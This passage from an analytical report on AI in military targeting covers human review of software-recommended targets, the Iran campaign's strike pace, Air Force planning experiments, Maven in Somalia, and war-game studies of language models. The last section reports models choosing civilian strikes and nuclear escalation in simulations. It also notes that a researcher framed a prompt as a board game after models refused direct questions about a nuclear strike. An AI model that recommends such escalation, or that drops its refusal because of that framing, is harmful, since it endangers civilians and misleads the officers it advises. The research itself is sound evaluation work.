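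A targeting force could do the same by hiding real mistakes from its own history, such as buildings that analysts mislabelled, among invented ones and checking whether reviewers catch both at similar rates. Each planted mistake should leave some evidence that a careful person could find, such as a playground in a recent image. Similarly, the researchers in the aircraft experiments left the hardest rounds out of their analysis of errors because the images hid a feature that participants needed.

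### Why live seeding is dangerous

Missing a fictional bomb in an airport screening test hurts nobody, but a targeting officer who fails to notice that a test target is fictional has approved a strike on it. Software must then remove the target before anyone acts on the approval, and a strike could go ahead if the software fails.

Suppose a force plants 300 false targets, reviewers miss 10 per cent of them, and the removal step fails once in 10,000 times. The chance that at least one false target reaches a strike unit is about 0.3 per cent. Even this small risk falls on people at the target's location, who never agreed to take part in a test, and it would rise to about 14 per cent if the force repeated the test every week for a year. A false entry could also spread to an ally's database and stay there long after the organisers had deleted the original.

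The safest method is to replay old cases on a separate network with no connection to weapons. However, staff may try harder because they know they are in an exercise. A force could reduce this effect by running replays often, at unannounced times, with the same screens and workload as real shifts.

Adding false targets to live reviews might be defensible in deliberate targeting, weeks before a strike, when analysts are still building the files. Organisers could give each false target coordinates that no weapon will accept, keep a list of the false targets outside the targeting cell, and hold back the whole batch until they had removed every one and checked the count. They should never do this during dynamic targeting. A crew with five minutes to stop a missile launcher can't spare one minute for a test, and if the crew began to suspect that urgent warnings were fake, the test would cause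 mistakes.

For live cases, a better check is a second review of a random sample, like the one proposed earlier for unreferred cases. The second analyst should not see the first one's decisions. This catches fewer errors than seeding, because nobody knows in advance which cases are wrong, but the errors it finds are real and the force can correct them.

### Designs meant to deepen review

The rule proposed earlier for re-vetting old targets requires an analyst to describe a building before seeing its label. Analysts could likewise record their own judgment before seeing the software's answer. Any conflict between the two would then be on record, and the analyst would have to resolve it.

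Both aircraft experiments used this order, but neither included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether it helps. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a 2021 study of decisions about food. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a force that chooses software by user satisfaction could easily choose a less effective design.

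Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the software's recommendation has drawbacks. It uses up much of the time the software saves, and reviewers can become attached to their first answer and reject a correct recommendation. Hurried staff may also write "unclear" every time. But if the log keeps both the first and final answers, the force can see how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the recommendation, and an audit can establish how often the change was for the better.

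Showing reviewers why the software chose the compound sounds like an easier solution, but it may do little to help them spot a bad reason. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases, some with predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. Without AI, they diagnosed 73 per cent correctly. The biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw an explanation of its prediction, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, and the small improvement was not statistically significant. The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had relied on, but most clinicians did not recognise from them that it had relied on the wrong features.

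The dates and sources that Wei and Shu would display may do better, because a reviewer can check them. "The image is from 2019" is more useful than a coloured patch over a roof. Before relying on an explanation, a force should test it by showing some reviewers the output alone and others the output with the explanation, with a known share of wrong cases in both groups. The explanation helps if reviewers reject more wrong targets without rejecting more valid ones. If they accept more of both, it is only making them more likely to agree with the system.

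In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) make a broader case for slowing people down. They argue that targeting software increasingly reduces operators to approving its outputs, and that friction gives people room to doubt and verify. Their argument holds for friction that makes someone look at evidence, but not for delay alone.

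### A test at the scale of a campaign

The experiments so far show that some people resist bad advice on a simple task for about 12 minutes. To find out whether review can work in a campaign like the one in Iran, a force would need to test serving targeting staff on realistic files at a realistic pace for long enough that they get tired and start to trust the software.

Organisers could randomly assign cells to work either at the campaign's pace or with as much time as they wanted. Both groups would receive the same recommendations with the same seeded errors. A third group could work at the campaign's pace but judge each case before seeing the recommendation.

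Such a test is large but feasible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 70 per cent, each condition needs about 62 seeded errors, and somewhat more because errors reviewed by the same person are not fully independent. If one case in 100 contains a seeded error, each condition needs about 6,200 cases, which would take about 18 days at 340 targets a day. Seeding errors in one case in 20 would cut this to under four days, but Wolfe's results suggest that reviewers would then catch a larger share of errors than they do when errors are rarer.

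If the fast cells caught about as many errors as the unhurried ones, and rejected no more valid targets, that would strongly support the claim that a person can make a real decision at this pace. If they caught 40 per cent while the unhurried cells caught 90 per cent, the pace would be the problem, and the force would have to add reviewers or approve fewer targets a day. The worst result would be a low score in every condition, even when reviewers had unlimited time and made their own judgment before seeing the output. More staff and slower work would not fix that, and the force could no longer count human approval as a safeguard for those targets.

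## When speed helps and when it harms

Whether reviewers can keep up depends largely on how a force uses the time its software saves. In targeting, "speed" can mean that analysts process information faster, commanders decide faster, or the force strikes more targets a day. A force can speed up analysis without deciding faster or striking more, and for most fixed targets that is probably the best use of the software.

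### Faster analysis, faster decisions and more strikes

According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that his people once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures are recalled, not measured, but the amount of material makes them believable. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

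Suppose a case used to take 100 minutes, with 97 spent gathering information and three analyzing it, the split Cukor describes. Software then cuts the gathering to seven minutes. The force can keep the three minutes of analysis and finish ten times as many cases, or it can handle the same number of cases and spend 93 minutes analyzing each one, which would make it much more likely to notice a playground.

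When automation saves time, commanders tend to use it to handle more cases rather than to review each one for longer. At the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, retired general Jack Shanahan said he used to tell people that automation would give analysts more time for review. He is no longer sure, because the pressure to "do more" has become so intense.

Faster decisions shorten the wait between a finished file and an approval. Shanahan said the process can take less than ten minutes for dynamic targets. But faster approval helps only if the strike would otherwise be delayed. If the nearest aircraft is 40 minutes away and can set off before the approval, a commander gains nothing by approving the strike in one minute instead of ten. The flight leaves time for checks, provided that someone can still call off the strike.

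Striking more targets a day requires aircraft, munitions and enough targets worth hitting, and software supplies only part of that. Striking more targets also increases the number of errors, even if reviewers are as careful as before. If one target in 100 is wrong, a force that increases its strikes from 100 a day to 1,000 will make ten wrong strikes a day instead of one.

### What a minute is worth

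Speed helps most when people are under attack. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears 20 kilometres from a ship, the crew has about 67 seconds before it hits. There is more time to strike a launcher parked under a bridge, but it may drive off or fire. A building that has stood for 20 years will almost certainly be there tomorrow, so an extra hour of checking before a strike does little harm.

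The crew of the USS *Vincennes* was under time pressure when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The Navy's investigation found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. He also had good reason to fear waiting, because the year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the *Stark* had not fired back.

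All 290 people on the airliner died, 66 of them children. In *From Promise to Peril*, Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) blame human errors combined with a misidentification by the ship's new Aegis system. Kreps writes that investigators found the system had performed as designed, and that operators misread ambiguous signals under stress because they had not prepared enough for such conditions. After eight years of litigation, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million.

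The captain of the *Vincennes* had no time for a half-hour review, but a second sailor could have read the altitude off the display in a few seconds and seen that the aircraft was climbing, not descending. Crews under time pressure therefore need very short, rehearsed checks of the facts most likely to change the decision. The case is a poor argument for dropping checks altogether, and it doesn't justify rushing a strike on a building.

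### The pace of the Iran campaign

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 2,000 in its first days, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Klare reports a White House count from 8 April of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. These included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, leaving about 8,000 of other kinds.

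If US forces had hit 2,000 targets after 96 hours, as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer declared in June, they averaged about 333 a day over the second, third and fourth days. They hit the remaining 11,000 at about 324 a day. The opening day, which planners had the longest to prepare for, was therefore roughly three times as busy as the average later day.

How much of this AI made possible is uncertain. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that without AI it would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out the strikes as they happened. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but does not name the earlier campaign it is comparing. Admiral Cooper described a smaller increase. In a video quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future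 AI-powered warfare*, he said the first 24 hours were nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" strikes on Iraq in 2003. If "scale" means the number of targets, American forces hit more than 500 in a day in 2003 without Maven. In that case, the software's main contribution may have been to let far fewer people plan the strikes.

### Did the pace bring results?

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor (2026) that American leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war in Iran surprised them. In the interview, which appears in the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, he said that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. The systems do not address whether more strikes will win the war.

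The course of the war gives him some support. The strikes of the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son took over. In July, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that strategic air power failed again, even with AI.

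After four days of bombing Iran, Hegseth called the results "incredible" and "historic". Klare reports that Pentagon officials also argued in the first months of the war that fast targeting let US forces disable Iran's forces without a break, so that Iran could not rebuild them. Shanahan has doubts about the pace but agrees that the strikes devastated Iran's conventional military at the very start.

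Both sides may be right, because Iran did not try to win the conventional fight. According to Shanahan, its leaders expected to lose it and instead used thousands of cheap drones to wage an economic war. Destroying air defences faster does little against that strategy. Iran's continued attacks show that rapid strikes did not stop it from fighting, but not that a slower campaign would have done better. Iran might have launched many more missiles in March if the first week's strikes had taken a month.

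Shanahan objects to "bragging" about 1,000 targets a day because nobody explains what the strikes are for. He said ten might be enough if they were the right ten. In every American conflict, he said, he has seen a force work through its prepared list in about two weeks, after which commanders start asking for more targets. The new ones are probably less valuable than those at the top of the original list, and staff have had less time to study them. Under pressure to keep up the count, people therefore approve less valuable targets on weaker evidence, and Shanahan fears that this is when they will start rubber-stamping.

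### Eighty-four reviewers

A careful review of 1,000 targets takes fewer people than the number suggests. If two people review each target separately for 30 minutes, the work comes to

1,000 × 2 × 0.5 hours = 1,000 person-hours.

On 12-hour shifts, that requires 84 people a day, with 42 on duty at any time. This is about one in 1,000 of Maven's users. At the campaign's average of 340 targets a day, 29 people would be enough, though a force would need more to cover days off.

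A cell of 20 people, like the XVIII Airborne Corps' cell, has 240 person-hours in a day. With 1,000 targets, that allows 14.4 person-minutes per target, or just over seven minutes from each of two reviewers. If both reviewers spent the full half-hour on each target, the cell could review 240 targets a day. That would leave 760 unreviewed on the first day and 100 on an average day.

Feldstein has suggested a much smaller figure, about 70 seconds per target when a force strikes 1,000 in a day. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 gives 86 seconds, and that assumes one team reviews every target in turn. Many people can work in parallel, and they can start before the war. Six people on 12-hour shifts could do the 1,000 hours of review in the two weeks before the first strike. For deliberate targets, then, review doesn't have to keep pace with the strikes. When a force runs short of time on the first day,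 the cause is usually too few staff or too little planning.

This calculation holds only if the reviewers are qualified, and Shanahan said that Central Command probably had too few targeting experts and that the military has too few worldwide. Reviewers would also need extra time to settle disagreements. If they disagreed on one target in ten and a third person spent half an hour on each of those, the first day would take another 50 hours of work, which would require about four more people.

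Despite this need, the Pentagon has been cutting the staff who specialise in protecting civilians. According to Thompson and colleagues, their number fell from 40 to nine, leaving seven civilians and two members of the military. The inspector general's report of May 2026 found that the department had not fully carried out any of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. Thompson and colleagues describe the legal finding more cautiously than Just Security did, writing that the Pentagon "may not be in compliance" with a policy that federal law requires it to have.

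The 31 people who left mostly helped commands learn how civilians get hurt and how to prevent it. Not all of them reviewed targets, so subtracting them from the 84 would be misleading. The civilian-harm teams at Central Command are closer to the strikes, and sources told CNN that short staffing there and at other commands probably contributed to the Minab strike. A former civilian-protection adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, writing for Human Rights Watch, says that senior commanders came to see civilian casualties as "operationally counterproductive" as well as tragic. If they were right, the cuts weaken the force even by Hegseth's standard of lethality.

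### Battle plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force tested AI-generated plans in a series of 2025 experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, AI sped up planning sevenfold without making more mistakes than people did. The second and third experiments are better documented.

In DASH-2, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that picks the best available weapon for a target someone has already identified. The Air Force compared crews working alone with crews using the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which is about 400 times the rate.

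Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Claude said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both statements can be true if the human plans also had many faults. Henley adds that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

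Two of the teams each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of those 300 are valid, 90 are faulty, and a planner checking one option a minute would need five hours to find them. Even checking the ten plans generated in eight seconds would take 20 minutes at two minutes each, longer than people took to write three plans by hand. A commander needs two or three good options, so software that discarded its weaker plans would save more time than software that wrote 300.

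In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British personnel faced harder problems, such as finding a new base for aircraft after an attack on their original one or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools were up to 90 per cent faster, and the best one scored 97 per cent.

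Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). He had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Some participants were junior, and most had trained for air operations, not for problems that also involve ships, space and electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot under pressure but the software retained. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up all the data and rewritten the documents so its software could process them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for real operations, and writing these plans is one of 13 steps in producing an order that a unit can carry out.

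The 97 per cent figure also compares the best of several tools with people's typical performance. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average team, or the best tool with the best team. The Air Force's article omits how many plans the judges scored and whether they knew which ones came from software. Weather had caused errors in DASH-2, but DASH-3 included it only as events that the organisers announced manually.

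Still, the results suggest that software can save a planner a lot of time on a hard problem. A crew that gets a usable plan in one minute instead of 19 could spend ten of the 18 minutes it saves checking the target's identity and still finish sooner than with the old method. Neither experiment tested this use of the time. The scores measured whether a plan would work, and a tool can write a valid plan to bomb a school if the file lists it as a naval building.

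### Early Maven in Somalia

Many claims that AI protects civilians lack figures from real wars. Namir Shabibi tried to supply some in an investigation that Airwars published in November as *Maven's dawn* (2026) and The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived there with the two years after. The journalist Katrina Manson dates its arrival to December 2017.

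Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the main figures. The rates per strike in the table are calculated from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

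Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from more deaths per strike. The change from one strike in seven to one in five is less certain, because with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

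Other changes could also have caused both increases. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule that strikes must be nearly certain not to harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa at the time, said the old standard required more evidence before a strike. The War Horse lists informants, full-motion video and intercepted communications as some of that evidence. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

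The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so Shabibi's "before" period already includes them. Comparing April to November 2017 with the months after December would separate the two changes better, but it would involve even fewer strikes. Knowing which strikes used AI would help most, but the Pentagon rarely discloses that and may not know itself, as with the 2024 strikes in Iraq.

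Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, and a weaker claim than saying Maven caused the deaths. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somalia figures can't settle whether that is true of today's much better software, but they show how a force that strikes more often can kill more civilians even if each strike is no more dangerous than before.

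Shabibi also describes one case in which faster detection may have led to a mistake. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said he was a farm worker on his way home with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that the attack had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody had established who was in it.

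### A test for speed

Speed becomes a liability when the expected harm from skipping a check is greater than the value of the minutes saved. The earlier formula for referrals can express this, with *p* as the chance of error, *d* as the share of errors caught and *L* as the loss from a wrongful strike. If the check takes *t* minutes and each minute of delay costs *v*, skipping the check is a mistake when

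*p* × *d* × *L* > *v* × *t*.

The longest check worth making therefore lasts *p* × *d* × *L* / *v* minutes. The values below are invented and use the same scale as before, where a wrongful strike counts as a loss of 1,000 units.

Suppose a fixed target, an ordinary building at the edge of a base, was last checked seven years ago. In the model of data age, about 13 per cent of such records are wrong. If civilians have moved into one in ten of the buildings with wrong records, the chance of a wrongful strike is 1.3 per cent. If a wrongful strike counts as a loss of 1,000 units, a 30-minute review that catches half of these errors prevents an expected loss of 0.013 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 6.5 units. Suppose also that destroying the building is worth 50 units if it is still military, and that there is one chance in 1,000 that the enemy will empty it during the half-hour. The expected loss from the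 delay is then 0.05 units, so the review is worthwhile even if the reviewers' time is valued at another 5 units. Leaving out the reviewers' time, a delay of nearly three days would still be justified.

The need for surprise could change the answer. If waiting meant a 20 per cent chance that the enemy would empty the building, the loss from the delay would be 10 units and the test would favour striking at once. But this applies only if the planner has left the review until the morning of the attack, because the same half-hour review a week earlier would cause almost no loss.

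A drone films what looks like a missile launcher, with a 3 per cent chance that it is really a fuel truck. Half of all launchers leave within an hour, and an escape counts as a loss of 300 units. A five-minute review that catches half of the errors prevents an expected loss of 15 units. But the launcher has a 5.6 per cent chance of leaving in that time, an expected loss of about 17 units, so the review does slightly more harm than good. If a second person watched the video for one minute, they might catch only a third of the errors, which would prevent an expected loss of 10 units, but the delay would add an expected loss of only about 3.5.

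| Target | Check | Loss prevented | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building at the edge of a base | 30 minutes | 6.5 | 0.05 | Check |
| Parked launcher | 5 minutes | 15 | 17 | Skip this check, narrowly |
| Parked launcher | 1 minute | 10 | 3.5 | Check |
| Launcher raised to fire | 1 minute | 10 | 39 | Strike |

The last row assumes an even chance that the launcher will fire within five minutes. Even then, whether to check first depends on *p*, the chance of a mistake. If *p* were 15 per cent instead of 3, the one-minute check would prevent a loss of 50 units and would be worth the delay. The crew of the *Vincennes* faced a similar problem, in which waiting was dangerous and the chance of error was high.

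The test can't replace the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. It also depends on values for *p* and *d* that hardly anyone has measured. Larry Lewis, who founded a center on AI and autonomy at the Center for Naval Analyses, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up that kind of error if it just copies current military tasks. He worries more about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides. Without those checks, a force that saves time can't count the mistakes caused by the added speed.

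Even with rough values, the test can help a force divide its reviewers' time. Suppose 300 of a day's 340 targets are fixed and 40 are fleeting. A cell of 20 reviewers has 14,400 person-minutes. If it spends five minutes on each fleeting target, or 200 in total, it has about 47 minutes for each fixed one. On a day with 1,000 targets, most of them fixed, the same cell would have to start its reviews days earlier or approve fewer strikes.

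## Whether language models recommend escalating a conflict

Software that drafts battle plans can also suggest responses to a crisis before anyone has decided to fight. Researchers have tested whether language models tend to recommend escalating a conflict, mostly by having them play national leaders in war games. The models often chose force and sometimes nuclear weapons. But the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the crisis, and the same model can seem restrained in one test and reckless in another.

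### How a simulated crisis works

Many of these experiments build on a design that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024, which Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. One language model plays eight countries, each with its own history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chooses from 27 moves, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. A language model then summarises the results, and all eight countries receive the summary before they move again. Each move has a score for how far it escalates the conflict, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear attack. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers ran each simulation ten times.

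Rivera's team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated the conflict early on, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear moves. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, was the most aggressive. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional US–China crisis to 107 national security experts and to models simulating teams of such experts. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the details of the scenario. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results to Rivera's in 2025 with 12 newer models. Newer models have since replaced those 12 as well.

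*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the design to study targeting. Drinkall ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. These models are also out of date. Six countries could each make three moves a turn for 14 turns. Their 30 options included strikes on airbases, bridges, a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city.

All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates of 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A simulation allowed at most 252 moves across all countries, so Llama's civilian strikes were about 1.4 per cent of that maximum. That is still alarming, because the options were clearly labelled, with terms such as "refugee camp". The models also chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target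 a death toll based on past attacks, and the average for the targets they chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In the best-known recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other and against themselves. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The makers of all three models have since released newer ones.

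Accounts differ on what happened in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to nuclear threats, while Payne's paper gives 95 per cent (20 of 21 games) both for nuclear signalling by the two sides and for tactical nuclear use. "Tactical nuclear use" covers every move ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those moves are threats of a strategic attack. Some of the 20 games counted as tactical nuclear use may therefore have included threats but no nuclear explosion.

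All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that the game's accident rule caused two of these wars. Under this rule, a nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of the two games and several tactical strikes in the other. In the third game, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, the only model to do so.

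No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even when it was losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but his game's scoring probably explains part of it. The side that made the more extreme move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. The models weren't given the numbers behind each option, but they were given the results of earlier turns. A side that conceded usually lost territory and got nothing in return, whereas in a real crisis a concession might end the fighting.

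### One model, very different results

Two studies from August 2026 also tested GPT-5.2. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that sells planning software to the Pentagon. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that could turn nuclear. In those 76, eight models had to recommend one of five options: no conflict escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The other seven models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts and gave each one to every model five times, for about 380,000 answers.

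Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about these crises. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) got almost the opposite result with GPT-5.2. He asked nine models to advise Alpha, the only nuclear power in a fictional contest over a resource called oranium. In the prompt, he described an academic game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and ruled out retaliation. Nine rounds had already taken place, and the model chose only the last move. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when Alpha was about to win without one.

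| Test | Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached the tactical-use level in 17 per cent of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns | Reached it in every game |
| Touchent | Advise the only nuclear power in a game it is expected to win | Launch in 93 to 100 per cent of answers |

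Payne's percentages are not directly comparable with the others because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. Jensen's and Touchent's percentages are both based on single answers, but they still differ by a factor of nearly 50 or more, so no single number can describe how aggressive GPT-5.2 is.

### Deadlines, wording and the moves on offer

In Payne's games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The most extreme move it typically made in a game also rose, from deploying nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening prompts. One included warnings that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. The best evidence that the deadline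 had its own effect comes from a less dramatic scenario, in which mining permits expired after 15 turns and whoever held more territory won them all. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in both games it played in that scenario.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) supports the idea that a known end point makes war more likely. In 80 basic games with four models, 65 per cent ended in war. In another 80, the players learned that the game would last exactly ten rounds, and every game ended in war. Letting players communicate reduced the share to 42.5 per cent. Game theorists would expect a known end point to have this effect, because a player who knows which round is the last has no future cooperation to protect. A model might take a staff officer's "we have 12 hours" to mean that nothing matters afterwards, even if the officer did not mean that.

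Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model escalates. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland and found that framing the scenario around coercion raised the rate of conflict escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a needless nuclear attack in 40 per cent of runs when Touchent prompted it in English, and in none when he prompted it in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate for the English prompt to 93 per cent. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent.

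Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, see this sensitivity as good news because users can make models less likely to escalate. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Its average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, reduced the score to 3.33. Prompting the model to consider ways to de-escalate before it moved cut the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear moves. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

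Their experiment shows that a simple fix can work, but also that the model's advice depends on who writes the prompt. An officer who asks for bold options could presumably raise the score just as easily. They acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always advised giving way would get an excellent score even though its advice would be useless to a country under attack.

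The objective may matter more than the wording. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe games they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. Two nuclear powers in a border dispute avoided war, even after one gained tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

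League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the free choice of moves or the lack of a set goal kept the earlier games peaceful. They propose varying the two separately in a few hundred runs with one model. Jensen's team has some evidence on the effect of a fixed list of moves. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of the answers about nuclear crises and 39 per cent of the rest. The models' own proposals mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. For 28 of 40 proposals, at least one reviewer matched the proposal to the model's usual choice. A fixed list therefore removes some nuance, but it probably isn't the main reason that models choose force.

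### From a war game to a staff officer's request

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both use war games to study nuclear crises, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between AI players reveal how models behave but very little about how people would fight. They suggest that models escalate conflicts partly because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, while leaders discuss their doubts in private. They would rather use models to write scenarios and analyse transcripts, with people making the decisions.

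Payne agrees that nobody plans to let a chatbot launch missiles, but he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". A force considering using a model this way would benefit from knowing the model's own tendencies, whatever they reveal about human leaders.

The lack of real stakes is a weaker objection than it seems, because people in war games don't face real stakes either, and a model gets only text whether the crisis is simulated or real. How the text presents the problem is a bigger difference. A staff officer would probably describe a blockade and ask for five options, without casting the model as a leader whose regime is about to fall. Touchent presented his scenario as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked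 directly about a nuclear strike. A model that chose to launch in the game might therefore refuse an officer who asked openly.

These experiments also do not show whether the models are more aggressive than the officers they would advise. Jensen's team collected no human answers. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both people and models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, so some escalation is normal when a crisis worsens. Other simulations have had less extreme results than Payne's. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes AI games in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

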